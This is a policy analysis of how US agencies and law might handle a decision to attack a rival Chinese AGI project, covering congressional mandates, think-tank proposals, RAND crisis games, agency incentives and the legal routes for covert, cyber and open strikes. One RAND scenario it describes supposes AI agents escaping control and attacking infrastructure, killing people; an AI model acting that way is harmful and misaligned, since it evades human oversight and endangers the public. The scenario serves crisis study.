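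The membership also suggests that Congress did not have war plans in mind. The under secretary for policy, who helps the secretary write the guidance for contingency plans and review the plans, is not on the list, and neither are the heads of Indo-Pacific Command and Cyber Command. The secretary can add representatives from anywhere in the Pentagon, but the State Department and the CIA have no seats.

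The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by early December 2026 if it started on time. Section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings or publish minutes, so outsiders may not learn whether the committee has kept to the schedule until its report appears. The report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal mandate ends eleven months after that deadline.

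Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed to go much further in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Pentagon's chief AI officer an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The officer would define tiers of AGI to guide what the intelligence agencies collect. A special cell would follow Chinese progress towards AGI, using secret reporting from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would keep a classified database of China's military AI programmes, with their key people, suppliers and expected timelines. It would also look for weaknesses in rival systems that American forces could exploit.

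The officer would also run war games about AGI crises and write plans for responding to them. Within a year, the officer would work with the Joint Staff and the combatant commands to produce a plan for including the findings in contingency plans. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time with leading AI laboratories and companies.

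This would give the Pentagon people, whom it badly needs, who could question the NSA's account of a foreign project. It would also put the estimate, the war games and the advice on countermeasures in one office. The office would have no access to foreign networks and command no forces, so it could not gain the position of the German general staff. But a cell that had spent a year finding weaknesses in Chinese AI might not be the best judge of whether to exploit them.

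The amendment's countermeasures are for "adversary artificial intelligence-enabled military capabilities". It does not order a plan to attack an AI project, and updating a contingency plan might only mean preparing for better Chinese drones. A proposed amendment also creates no duties. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote, and it rejects most of the thousand or more that members file in a typical year. Those that pass must still survive negotiations with the Senate. Whether or not it became law, Harrigan's text is good evidence that at least one member of Congress thought existing contingency plans took too little account of AGI.

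### Stokes's proposed exercise

The most explicit public call for planning came two months later from Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who now works at CNAS. In a report published on 27 August 2026, he considers what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. His recommendations include an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese project, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

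In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes writes that a state which had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to a French summary, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also discusses military strikes on data centres, including preventive ones, and calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

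The arms analyst William Hartung, of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, replied that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what somebody might do with them later. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) put that charge in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes on Chinese data centres so openly would poison the atmosphere.

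Hartung is right about the danger, and Stokes largely agrees. They disagree over whether it is safer to study the option or leave it alone. An exercise might show that no attack would delay China for long, and it would be much better to learn this before a crisis. Stokes's own report gives reasons for patience. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail, and that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not have AGI as its guiding aim.

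The exercise's conclusions would depend heavily on who designed it. In 1912, German staff officers rigged a war game by choosing assumptions that made an eastern campaign look hopeless. If the Pentagon and the NSA wrote the scenario, estimated China's response and judged the result, they could make an attack look necessary or impossible without intending to deceive anyone.

Deciding in advance what evidence would justify an attack has some merit, because officials would find it harder to lower a written threshold during a crisis. But every analyst would then know which finding might start a war, and some might word their reports to permit an attack or to prevent one.

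### Strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iran responded to the American military operation Epic Fury with drone attacks that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures, and water damage from the systems that put out the fires. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

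The attacks show that a government at war may treat a commercial data centre as a military target, and that drones can disable one at least for a while. They are a poor guide to a strike on China, because the war had already begun and the buildings stood in small Gulf states without nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, where only "the most aggressive strategic attacks" would reach them. It also warns that planners will have to think harder about protection if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge sites.

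Iran's stated reason would not easily apply either. Iran claimed that the Bahrain site was helping the American military during a war, whereas a government attacking a Chinese laboratory in peacetime would be citing what the laboratory might build.

A strike can require years of planning by people few presidents would ever meet. After American bombers hit the Fordo plant in June 2025, General Caine said that an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies how to destroy such sites, had started work on it in 2009. The officer and a colleague spent more than fifteen years studying the plant, and realised early on that the United States had no bomb able to destroy it.

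Most data centres stand above ground, so hitting one would be much easier than hitting Fordo. It would be harder to find out which buildings held the dangerous work and whether the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere. A missile can destroy the chips, but not a copy in another city or what the engineers have learned. Stokes wants agencies to work out which facilities they would attack and with what weapons, and to consider the risk of general war. The planners of the Fordo strike knew that the centrifuges were inside the mountain. Planners targeting an AI project might have only an estimate of where the work was, and it could be wrong by the time the bombers arrived.

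### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In testimony to Congress, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND called for broader plans. He said the government should have plans ready for a loss of control over AI and for a surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead". He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as writing, "At RAND, we are planning for it."

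RAND's main method is a series of games called Day After AGI. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of them for officials, companies, academics and foreign partners. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set twelve to eighteen months ahead, and they discuss what to recommend. In a second round, the crisis usually gets worse. Notetakers record what the players needed to know and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

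The Chinese crash programme came in the first round of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the second round, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players then had to assess that claim as well as the intelligence about China. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

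In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Smith, Predd and colleagues ran the scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. By their count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, and only one run was played entirely by officials.

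The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and considered moving forces to forestall Chinese action against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They leaned towards more aggressive action because they were uncertain about further attacks.

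This is a serious problem for anyone writing a plan in advance. Indo-Pacific Command can plan a war with China in great detail, because that is its job. If its plan were the most complete one available when the attack came, officials might use it before they knew who was responsible, and lose the one partner they needed. In every run, players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening defences around infrastructure and military communications.

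Players said the United States had not "done the thinking" to produce a plan for shutting down infected systems. This is weak evidence that no such plan exists, because most of the players were analysts who would not have known about a secret one. The officials among them may not have known either, which would also be a problem.

The games also leave out the drafting stage, where a staff has the most influence, because RAND's researchers write the options. They show how officials choose among options, but little about how a command would draft them or what it would leave out. Smith and his colleagues plan to have players criticise ready-made plans in future runs, which would come closer to covering that stage. The games also cover a wide range of subjects. Shenk and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, a crisis in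 which attacking a rival's data centre would hardly help.

### Who prepares the diplomatic option

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players concluded that they needed help from other countries, including China, and that nobody could set up the contacts in time. They wanted a private line to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, with officials on both sides who already knew each other and the subject.

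When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. In early September, Stokes said the best result he could imagine from the next round was that both sides would call it constructive. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November went further than that, at least in words.

Leaders need a proposal to make as well as a channel to the other side. If Washington believed a Chinese laboratory was close to a dangerous breakthrough, it would have to decide what it wanted China to stop and for how long. China would ask what American companies would stop in return, and each side would need some way to check that the other had complied. The people drafting such an offer would need to understand AI, verification and Chinese politics, and have some idea of what American companies would accept.

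The State Department is the natural choice to write the plans, with the National Security Council staff bringing in the other agencies. It writes strategies for countries and regions, but it has nothing like the system military commands use to draft, war-game and update plans for particular crises. Congress has done little to change this. Section 1535 gives the department no seat on the steering committee, and Harrigan's amendment names the Commerce and Energy departments for work on export controls, but not State.

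Diplomats may well have drafted proposals in secret, just as officers may have drafted plans. But the imbalance in staff and routine is plain, and it could determine what a president sees. The president might receive a plan with targets, forces and an estimate of the delay it would cause, along with a single page recommending urgent talks. The exercise Stokes wants would be a good place to correct this. The State Department could bring draft terms for a mutual pause, and the people playing the Chinese leadership could respond to them as seriously as to an attack.

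## What the agencies stand to gain or lose from acting

The people who would prepare an attack on a rival AI project work for organisations with budgets to protect and reputations to build. Those interests may not determine their advice, but a president who cannot check the advice should know about them. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen gave one of the best-known explanations of why armed forces tend to favour attack, which overlaps with what Snyder and Van Evera wrote about 1914.

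The four motives Posen identifies are control over events, autonomy, a larger budget and prestige. He starts from the idea that large organisations run on routine and so dislike surprises. An army has more reason than most to fear them, because it spends years preparing for wars it seldom fights. Attack also protects an army's autonomy, because civilians find a complicated offensive hard to follow and have little time to interfere if it succeeds quickly.

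Posen expected civilians to push back when they feared war. In the 1930s, for example, the Royal Air Force wanted bombers, and British ministers insisted on more fighters to defend the country. But his evidence that armed forces naturally prefer attack was fairly weak. Kimminau (2001), in *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy*, points out that when a military had an offensive doctrine, Posen did not check whether civilians had wanted it too.

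Jon Kimminau, an American air force officer, compared how strongly American officers and civilians favored attack in strategy texts they produced between 1995 and 2000. The officers favored it more overall, but the gap was large only in writing about military doctrine. Civilians were more aggressive about whether to act at all, while officers were more aggressive only about how to act. The texts predate Cyber Command and offer little evidence of what anyone advised in private. Still, they are a reason to expect that in an AI crisis politicians could be the first to demand an attack, and that officers could then make it larger or earlier than the politicians had imagined.

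### What Cyber Command gains

Cyber Command has wanted more autonomy almost since it opened. In November 2010, about a week after becoming fully operational, it was seeking a wider role in offensive operations around the world, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Command plans offensive actions* (2010). The White House worried about the legal implications, and the CIA argued that it and the State Department should handle covert operations. After an operation against Islamic State in 2016, the command's staff wrote that other agencies' procedures could not meet "the demand for speed, scale, and scope". One briefing described target vetting as "lengthy and difficult", CyberScoop reported. The first Trump administration relaxed the rules in 2018, and General Rudd told senators this year that a new national cyber strategy allows even more latitude.

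Congress also lets the command control nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget and has given it powers over training and procurement that usually belong to the armed services. Rudd says his forces meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Posen would expect a commander to say this, and it may also be true. Either way, the command gained its money and powers without attacking a major power's most valuable project, so it does not need such an attack to grow.

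Prestige may matter more, because cyber specialists began with little of it. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021) describes how the American military long treated their work as support for the people who did the fighting. To change this, leaders had to create careers that could take cyber experts to the highest levels of command, and let cyber units order combat units to fix their networks. Before his confirmation, Rudd similarly wrote that cyber was "not merely a supporting capability" and that commanders would need "potent offensive cyber capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026).

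Rudd is an imperfect example of professional self-interest, though. He spent his career in special operations and came from Indo-Pacific Command with no direct experience in cyber. He also advised against rushing to create a separate cyber service, the obvious next step for officers who wanted independence above all. But a new service might have taken over training and equipping cyber forces, so his caution is also consistent with wanting to keep the powers he was about to inherit.

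The command's daily work fits Posen's theory least well. Since 2018 it has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, under which operators confront adversaries in foreign networks continuously rather than waiting for an attack. Rudd told the House Armed Services Committee that the command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, and expected to exceed that in 2026. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate on the figures. The total is about 22 missions a day, but outsiders cannot tell how many were attacks and how many were routine defence. Rudd's statement to the Senate accounts for only a small fraction of the 2025 total, mentioning more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams look for intruders on a partner country's networks.

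Unlike an army in 1914, which could prove its worth only in a war, Cyber Command can do so every week, and that probably makes its officers less eager for one spectacular operation. But officers who deal with rival hackers every day may come to see sabotaging a laboratory as a somewhat bigger version of their normal work, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to see it that way.

In the command's early years, its leaders were surprisingly restrained when they talked publicly about attack. Part of the reason was probably the influence of signals intelligence and the nuclear forces, where people learn to be patient and to worry about escalation.

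### What an attack costs the spies

Before an operation, officials have to judge what information they would gain or lose from it, which they call the intelligence gain or loss. If Cyber Command attacked a Chinese laboratory through access that the NSA was using to spy on it, the NSA would probably stop getting intelligence from the laboratory, and investigators could use what they learned to find American spies elsewhere. Critics of the dual-hat arrangement already worry that Cyber Command's operations could expose the NSA's tools.

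The motives Posen describes therefore mostly favour restraint at the NSA. The agency's standing depends on knowing what nobody else knows, and a source inside a leading Chinese laboratory would become more valuable to it as the race went on. In an attack, the NSA would lose that source, and Cyber Command might get the credit for the result.

The loss is not always total. When American operators disrupted Islamic State's propaganda in 2016, intercepts showed that some militants had no idea what was happening to their accounts. People under attack may send useful messages that they would not otherwise have sent. A laboratory's staff, for instance, might reveal where they keep their backups. But the NSA would need some other access to intercept those messages.

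The CIA's interests are harder to predict because it both collects secrets and carries out sabotage. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) describes a 2010 dispute between the CIA and the military over who should conduct attacks online. The CIA regarded some of them as covert actions, which were traditionally its territory, while the military considered them part of its fight against terrorism. When the CIA objects to a military cyberattack, it may be protecting a source, its territory or both.

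### The Saudi-CIA website

In 2008 American military operators destroyed a website that the CIA was using to gather intelligence. The agency and the Saudi government had set it up as a honey pot, an online forum where intelligence officers could watch extremists talk to one another. Saudi officers had used it to arrest some of them before they could carry out attacks. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) revealed the dispute over the site, relying largely on four unnamed former senior officials. A copy of the report, NBC News Clone's *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain*, gives the details.

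Dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq each month, and American commanders believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on their troops. General Ray Odierno, the top American commander in Iraq, asked for the forum to be closed. A task force from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Justice Department, the National Security Council and the office of the director of national intelligence debated the request. The CIA argued that the government would lose a lot of intelligence if the forum closed. The NSA, directed by General Keith Alexander, sided with the military and called the takedown a legitimate way to defend American troops.

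The military won. One former official recalled that hardly anyone could argue with commanders once they had said soldiers were dying. Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for thirty years, was not surprised. He said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military would always sacrifice a clandestine operation if American lives might be in danger, and called the military "the gorilla in the room".

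The attack closed the forum but also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A participant in the meetings said everyone had understood the goal and only the effect had surprised them. Several Saudi princes were furious, although some Saudi officials had known about the plan. A counterterrorism official who defended the CIA's position said that the government had lost intelligence and damaged its relations with friendly services, and that the extremists had moved to other sites.

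Posen argues that attack appeals to soldiers partly because it gives them more control over events. Here the attack gave them much less control than they expected, even though the target was a single website. The case also suggests that intelligence agencies do not oppose attacks on principle. The NSA was willing to give up the site as a source, which belonged to the CIA and the Saudis, and its director oversaw the unit that carried out the attack.

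### Operation Glowing Symphony

Eight years later a similar argument reached the cabinet. In Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command planned to break into the accounts of Islamic State's propagandists, lock them out and delete their videos. Much of the material was on servers in other countries, and the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be affected. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) describes a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room about whether to tell those countries first.

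CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, wanted to notify the countries where the operations would take place, especially allies such as Germany. They feared that secret operations on an ally's territory would damage cooperation on intelligence and law enforcement. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, replied that existing authority did not require notification. Notification might also cause a leak that would warn Islamic State and show other adversaries what Cyber Command could do.

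Officials also disagreed about the operation itself. Volz (2020) reports in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* that at least one agency filed a formal objection, known as a "non-concur". The documents do not name the agency or explain its reasons, but a former official described part of the argument as "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". Marks likewise reports in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS* that other agencies feared for their intelligence operations. In a heavily redacted passage, Cyber Command's reviewers mention an unidentified adversary that had "exploited" an opportunity connected with the operation. This may mean that another government was watching American activity on Islamic State's networks, in which case the agencies risked more than losing track of the group's propagandists.

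Both sides got part of what they wanted. The government notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six. The operation was due to start at the end of September but began in November. The military did better in the long run, because frustration with the delay helped persuade the Trump administration to reduce other agencies' role in reviewing such operations.

The agencies disagreed about whether the operation had worked. Cyber Command counted it as a success because it had taken up the propagandists' time and resources. About a month into the campaign, intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because Islamic State had restored its material or moved it to new servers. A former defence official told Nakashima that the command tended to count a temporary disruption as success, while the analysts wanted proof that the effect had lasted.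 The same disagreement could arise before an attack on an AI laboratory. Cyber Command might tell the president that the attack would succeed, meaning that it would disrupt the laboratory temporarily, and the president might expect a lasting delay.

Carter's role also does not fit a simple division between an eager military and reluctant civilians. Cyber Command developed the campaign under pressure from him, a civilian who wanted it to do more against Islamic State. In both disputes, American forces were fighting an enemy that could do little to American networks in return, and officials did not have to consider a nuclear war.

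### What people do with cyber weapons in experiments

Researchers have used surveys and war games to study confrontations between nuclear powers, and most of the results are reassuring. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) analyses 2,993 responses from adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Each person advised one of two invented nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the respondent could choose cyber operations in reply.

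Only about 10 per cent of the respondents chose to escalate: 16 per cent of the Russians, 10 per cent of the Americans and 6 per cent of the Israelis. Offering them cyber operations did not make escalation more popular. Cyber operations may even have replaced more dangerous moves, since Americans recommended a show of military force as a proportional response 110 times without cyber options and 66 times with them. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports similar results from an earlier experiment, in which 52 per cent of 800 people recruited online chose to calm a crisis and 18 per cent preferred escalatory offensive options.

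These were members of the public, but officials have also been cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider studied American war games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that players used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun. The players worried that using these weapons would raise the risk of nuclear war.

A later game had less reassuring results. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, a rival stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that their country had secret access to the rival's nuclear command system and could probably stop it from launching, though nobody knew how long the access would last. Other teams learned that the rival had the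 same access to theirs. A third group had both the access and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

| What the team's country had | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 21% |
| Access and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Fear of a vulnerability mostly made teams careful, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Schneider and her co-authors had expected that it might drive teams to strike first. Teams with access took more risks. Almost half of those with access and no vulnerability used that access in the first crisis, when most teams were still relying on diplomacy and sanctions. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence. Some vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving lower-level commanders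 or automatic systems the power to launch nuclear weapons, in order to protect their ability to retaliate.

The nuclear results come from a small number of teams, probably about ten. The designers also made the access much more powerful than real access was likely to be, and only 27 per cent of the players had government experience. An article in War on the Rocks acknowledges that players may not behave as real policymakers would, but says there may be no other data.

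None of these studies simulated anything very close to an AI crisis. Their players were reacting to a hostile act or a territorial dispute, whereas a government that sabotaged a laboratory would be starting the conflict. Nobody told the players that their rival might soon become too powerful to resist, which is the belief most likely to make a cautious leader gamble. The studies also tested leaders rather than agencies, so no player stood to lose an intelligence source, a budget or a promotion.

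The 2023 game still shows how an agency could influence a leader without recommending anything. Players became bolder after reading on a card that they had access and that it would probably work. The researchers wrote that card, but in a real crisis officers at Cyber Command and the NSA would write the equivalent.

### The stake in American AI

American agencies increasingly depend on models that American companies build, which could give them another reason to slow a rival. No agency is publicly known to have argued for sabotage on these grounds. The closest thing to evidence is in Rudd's statement to the Senate. He wants the command to adopt commercial advances quickly, and writes that the advantage will go to the side that can build and update models at scale "while also denying similar advantages to adversaries". But he is referring to adversaries who try to exploit American systems and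 data, and does not mention foreign laboratories.

In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's armaments programme would soon ruin their war plans. The NSA and Cyber Command could come to fear Chinese AI progress for a similar reason. If American models find security flaws faster than Chinese ones do, the NSA can break into more networks and Cyber Command can defend more of its own. A Chinese laboratory that caught up would take away much of this advantage. The agencies would then have a professional reason to fear its success, separate from any danger to the country, and might not notice the difference.

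But the agencies have less risky ways to keep the lead than sabotage. They can get new American models sooner, which they are already trying to do, or help companies protect those models from theft. Sabotage could also hurt the agencies themselves. If China retaliated against American data centres, it might cut off the models that American operators had come to depend on.

The agencies also don't always want what the companies want. Intelligence officials reportedly favoured pausing some of the companies' research on encryption because they feared that China might steal it. On balance, dependence on American AI probably adds more to the NSA's interest in watching foreign laboratories and guarding domestic ones than to anyone's interest in an attack. That could change if the American lead nearly disappeared, because the agencies would then have less to lose from Chinese retaliation against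 American models and more to gain from slowing Chinese ones.

### How each agency compares with the staffs of 1914

Of the agencies, Cyber Command is the most like a general staff. Its officers have knowledge that civilians lack, want fewer outside checks and gain standing from successful operations. Moltke's German staff could offer only one enormous offensive, but Cyber Command specialises in limited operations and would probably have several to suggest. A president looking for a step between doing nothing and going to war might turn to Cyber Command first. The risk is that its officers would present sabotage as a safe middle course because they were used to operations that had provoked little response.

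The NSA resembles a war-planning staff in its control over information. If the agency warns that an attack would mean losing an irreplaceable intelligence source, a president cannot easily check the claim. But the NSA usually has an interest in waiting, so it might watch a dangerous project for too long or exaggerate the value of what it was learning.

The CIA could argue for or against acting. It would have good reason to oppose a military attack that endangered its agents or its partners in foreign intelligence services, and it might then propose a secret operation of its own. That makes it a more reliable critic of others' plans than of its own. The German government had no comparable critic in 1914. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg could complain about the soldiers, but no rival organisation with its own secret sources both stood to lose from their offensive and had a say in the decision.

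Putting the NSA and Cyber Command under one officer weakens this protection, even though it has not made their staffs agree. Chesney (2018), in *Title 10 and Title 50 Issues*, discusses a report of a turf war between the NSA and an increasingly independent Cyber Command, partly over whether to keep collecting from a target or disrupt it. But when such a dispute reaches the top, one person settles it. In 2008 and again in 2016, the NSA director sided with those who wanted to disrupt the target. Two wartime cases do not establish a rule, and both directors may have been right, but the cases show that an NSA director will not always argue for continued collection.

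In both cases, the objections came mainly from the CIA and others outside that officer's control, who had their own sources and foreign partners to protect. In a case involving a Chinese AI laboratory, the source at risk might well belong to the NSA, and the CIA might not know enough about it to object on the NSA's behalf.

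## Who must approve an operation, and when Congress is told

Suppose the president decides to disable a data centre in China where a company is training a frontier model. The CIA could sabotage it in secret, Cyber Command could attack its computers in secret, or the Air Force could bomb it openly. American law has different rules for each. The first two might do the same damage, but different officials could approve them, and different members of Congress would hear about them at different times.

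### Covert action

If the CIA carried out the operation, it would count as covert action, and the president would first have to issue a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the operation must support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and be important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant role and state whether any outsider, such as an allied spy service, will take part. In an emergency, the president can approve the operation before the finding is written, but officials must record the decision at the time and produce the finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and agencies may not spend money on a covert action without one.

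The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, the president can report it to only eight members of Congress, often called the Gang of Eight. They are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and get a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or explain to the eight in writing why it is still too sensitive.

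A president who tells nobody in Congress in advance must inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion" and explain why, but the law sets no deadline. Sabotaging a Chinese AI project would be among the most sensitive covert actions, so a president would probably tell the eight at most.

None of these lawmakers could veto the operation. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, starting an intelligence activity does not require the committees' approval. They could object in private or try to cut off money for a longer campaign. They would struggle to get independent advice on whether the laboratory was dangerous, because few people able to give it would have clearance to discuss the operation.

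The finding is still a safeguard because it requires the president to take responsibility in writing and report significant changes. If operators first meant to slow a training run and later wanted to wreck equipment in a building full of engineers, the president would have to notify Congress again because of the new risk to life. The president must also have a written plan for what to do if that type of operation becomes public. In a confrontation with China, that plan might matter as much as the sabotage.

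### The military route

Cyber Command could attack the same data centre without a finding, because the law on covert action exempts "traditional" military activities. The law does not define these activities, but the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) quotes a 1991 description by congressional negotiators. Under that description, a US military commander directs the activities, they precede or accompany hostilities that are expected or under way, and the American role in the overall operation is apparent or will become public. Peacetime sabotage that the government hoped never to admit does not fit this description well.

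In 2018 Congress amended section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, to provide that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Such an operation is secret and under military command, and either the president or the defense secretary can authorise it. It must support certain information operations, defend against attacks and malicious cyber activity, or form part of a military operation plan approved "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by the President or the Secretary".

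The last few words of that third purpose could decide whether an attack on a laboratory qualifies. On a narrow reading, the attack must still be part of an approved operation plan, so staff officers would have to write it into one. On a broad reading, a direction from the president or the secretary is enough. Section 394 also says the operations it covers defend the United States and its allies. One lawyer could object that training a model is not an attack on anyone, and another could answer that the best defence is to stop a decisive weapon before it exists. If the operation were secret, nearly all the lawyers who settled the question would work for the government that wanted to act.

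Congress would usually hear about the attack afterwards. Section 395, which FindLaw reproduces in full, gives the defense secretary 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation to notify the four defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. An operation is sensitive if it passes two tests:

- The armed forces intend a cyber effect against a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not openly engaged in hostilities.
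- The operation has a medium or high rating on at least one of several risks. These are harm to other systems, the intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, and detection when the operators meant to stay hidden. The secretary can also simply decide that an operation belongs on the list.

An attack on a leading Chinese laboratory would easily pass the second test, since even an optimist would expect at least a medium chance of retaliation, but the Pentagon makes these ratings itself. The first test also has a possible gap, because the law refers to an effect against "a country", and most leading Chinese laboratories belong to companies. Officials who wanted to avoid giving notice could argue that they had attacked a business. However, section 396 of the U.S. Code would still require the Pentagon to report within 48 hours that it had used an approved cyber capability as a weapon, whoever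 the target was.

The armed services committees could get one warning before an attack. Under a 2019 law, when the president delegates cyber powers to the defense secretary, the secretary must tell both committees within 15 days. The same deadline applies when the secretary uses those powers to approve a concept of operations, and the notice must list the countries where the military may act. If the secretary approved a concept for operations in China in March and ordered an attack in June, the committees should have heard about the concept by mid-April. But the rule covers only delegated powers, so Congress might get less warning if the president personally approved the attack, which is the more serious decision.

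### The Pentagon's case for the 2018 law

The Pentagon had complained that it was often unclear whether a secret cyber operation was a military activity or a covert action, which might need a finding and would set off arguments with other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the negotiators who wrote the final bill accepted this complaint. They found that outside war zones the Pentagon could in practice propose only operations it was prepared to conduct openly, from computers traceable to the United States. They saw "no logical, legal, or practical reason" to let the armed forces act secretly on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace. They also accused the executive branch of having "squandered years in interagency deliberations".

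This argument is strong for operations such as disrupting hackers in the middle of an attack, where a unit that has to identify itself will probably fail, but weaker for sabotaging a laboratory. A finding need not take long, because a president can approve a covert action immediately and sign the papers within two days. The delays came largely from officials disputing which law applied. Congress could have ended that dispute by requiring a finding for the most dangerous operations and exempting the rest. Instead, it exempted them all and relied on being notified afterwards to catch the dangerous ones.

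### The authority to answer attacks

The same 2018 defense act also lets Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign networks to disrupt, defeat and deter cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The president and the defense secretary must first determine that the country is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. A 2022 law added a similar power against any foreign country that attacks the government or critical infrastructure.

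Building AI is not a cyberattack, so neither law covers an AI project just because it is frightening. But officials already describe the Chinese groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as a continuing danger to American infrastructure, and could cite their intrusions as the campaign of attacks needed for the determination. They would then have to show that disabling the laboratory would help stop the intrusions.

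Whether Cyber Command could claim the right to disable a laboratory's computers would depend on what the laboratory was doing. In her April testimony, Sutton cited industry research showing that hackers in all four countries were using AI in their operations. If Chinese state hackers were running their attacks from a laboratory's computers, Cyber Command could plausibly claim that right. If the laboratory was only training a model that hackers might use next year, the claim would fail, because the attacks have to be under way. Destroying a whole data centre to stop one group of hackers would also be hard to call proportional.

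The limits on the 2018 power would restrain a president less than they seem to. The act states that it does not restrict the secretary's other authority to conduct cyber operations. If government lawyers could not argue that an operation fell within those limits, they could rely on section 394, which has looser wording about defending the country.

### An open strike

A bombing raid would raise the question of whether the president could start a war alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited attacks without asking for its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves.

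Bombers might destroy a data centre in one night, so the 60-day limit would matter only if the fighting continued. By then, Congress would be voting on a war with China rather than on the original strike.

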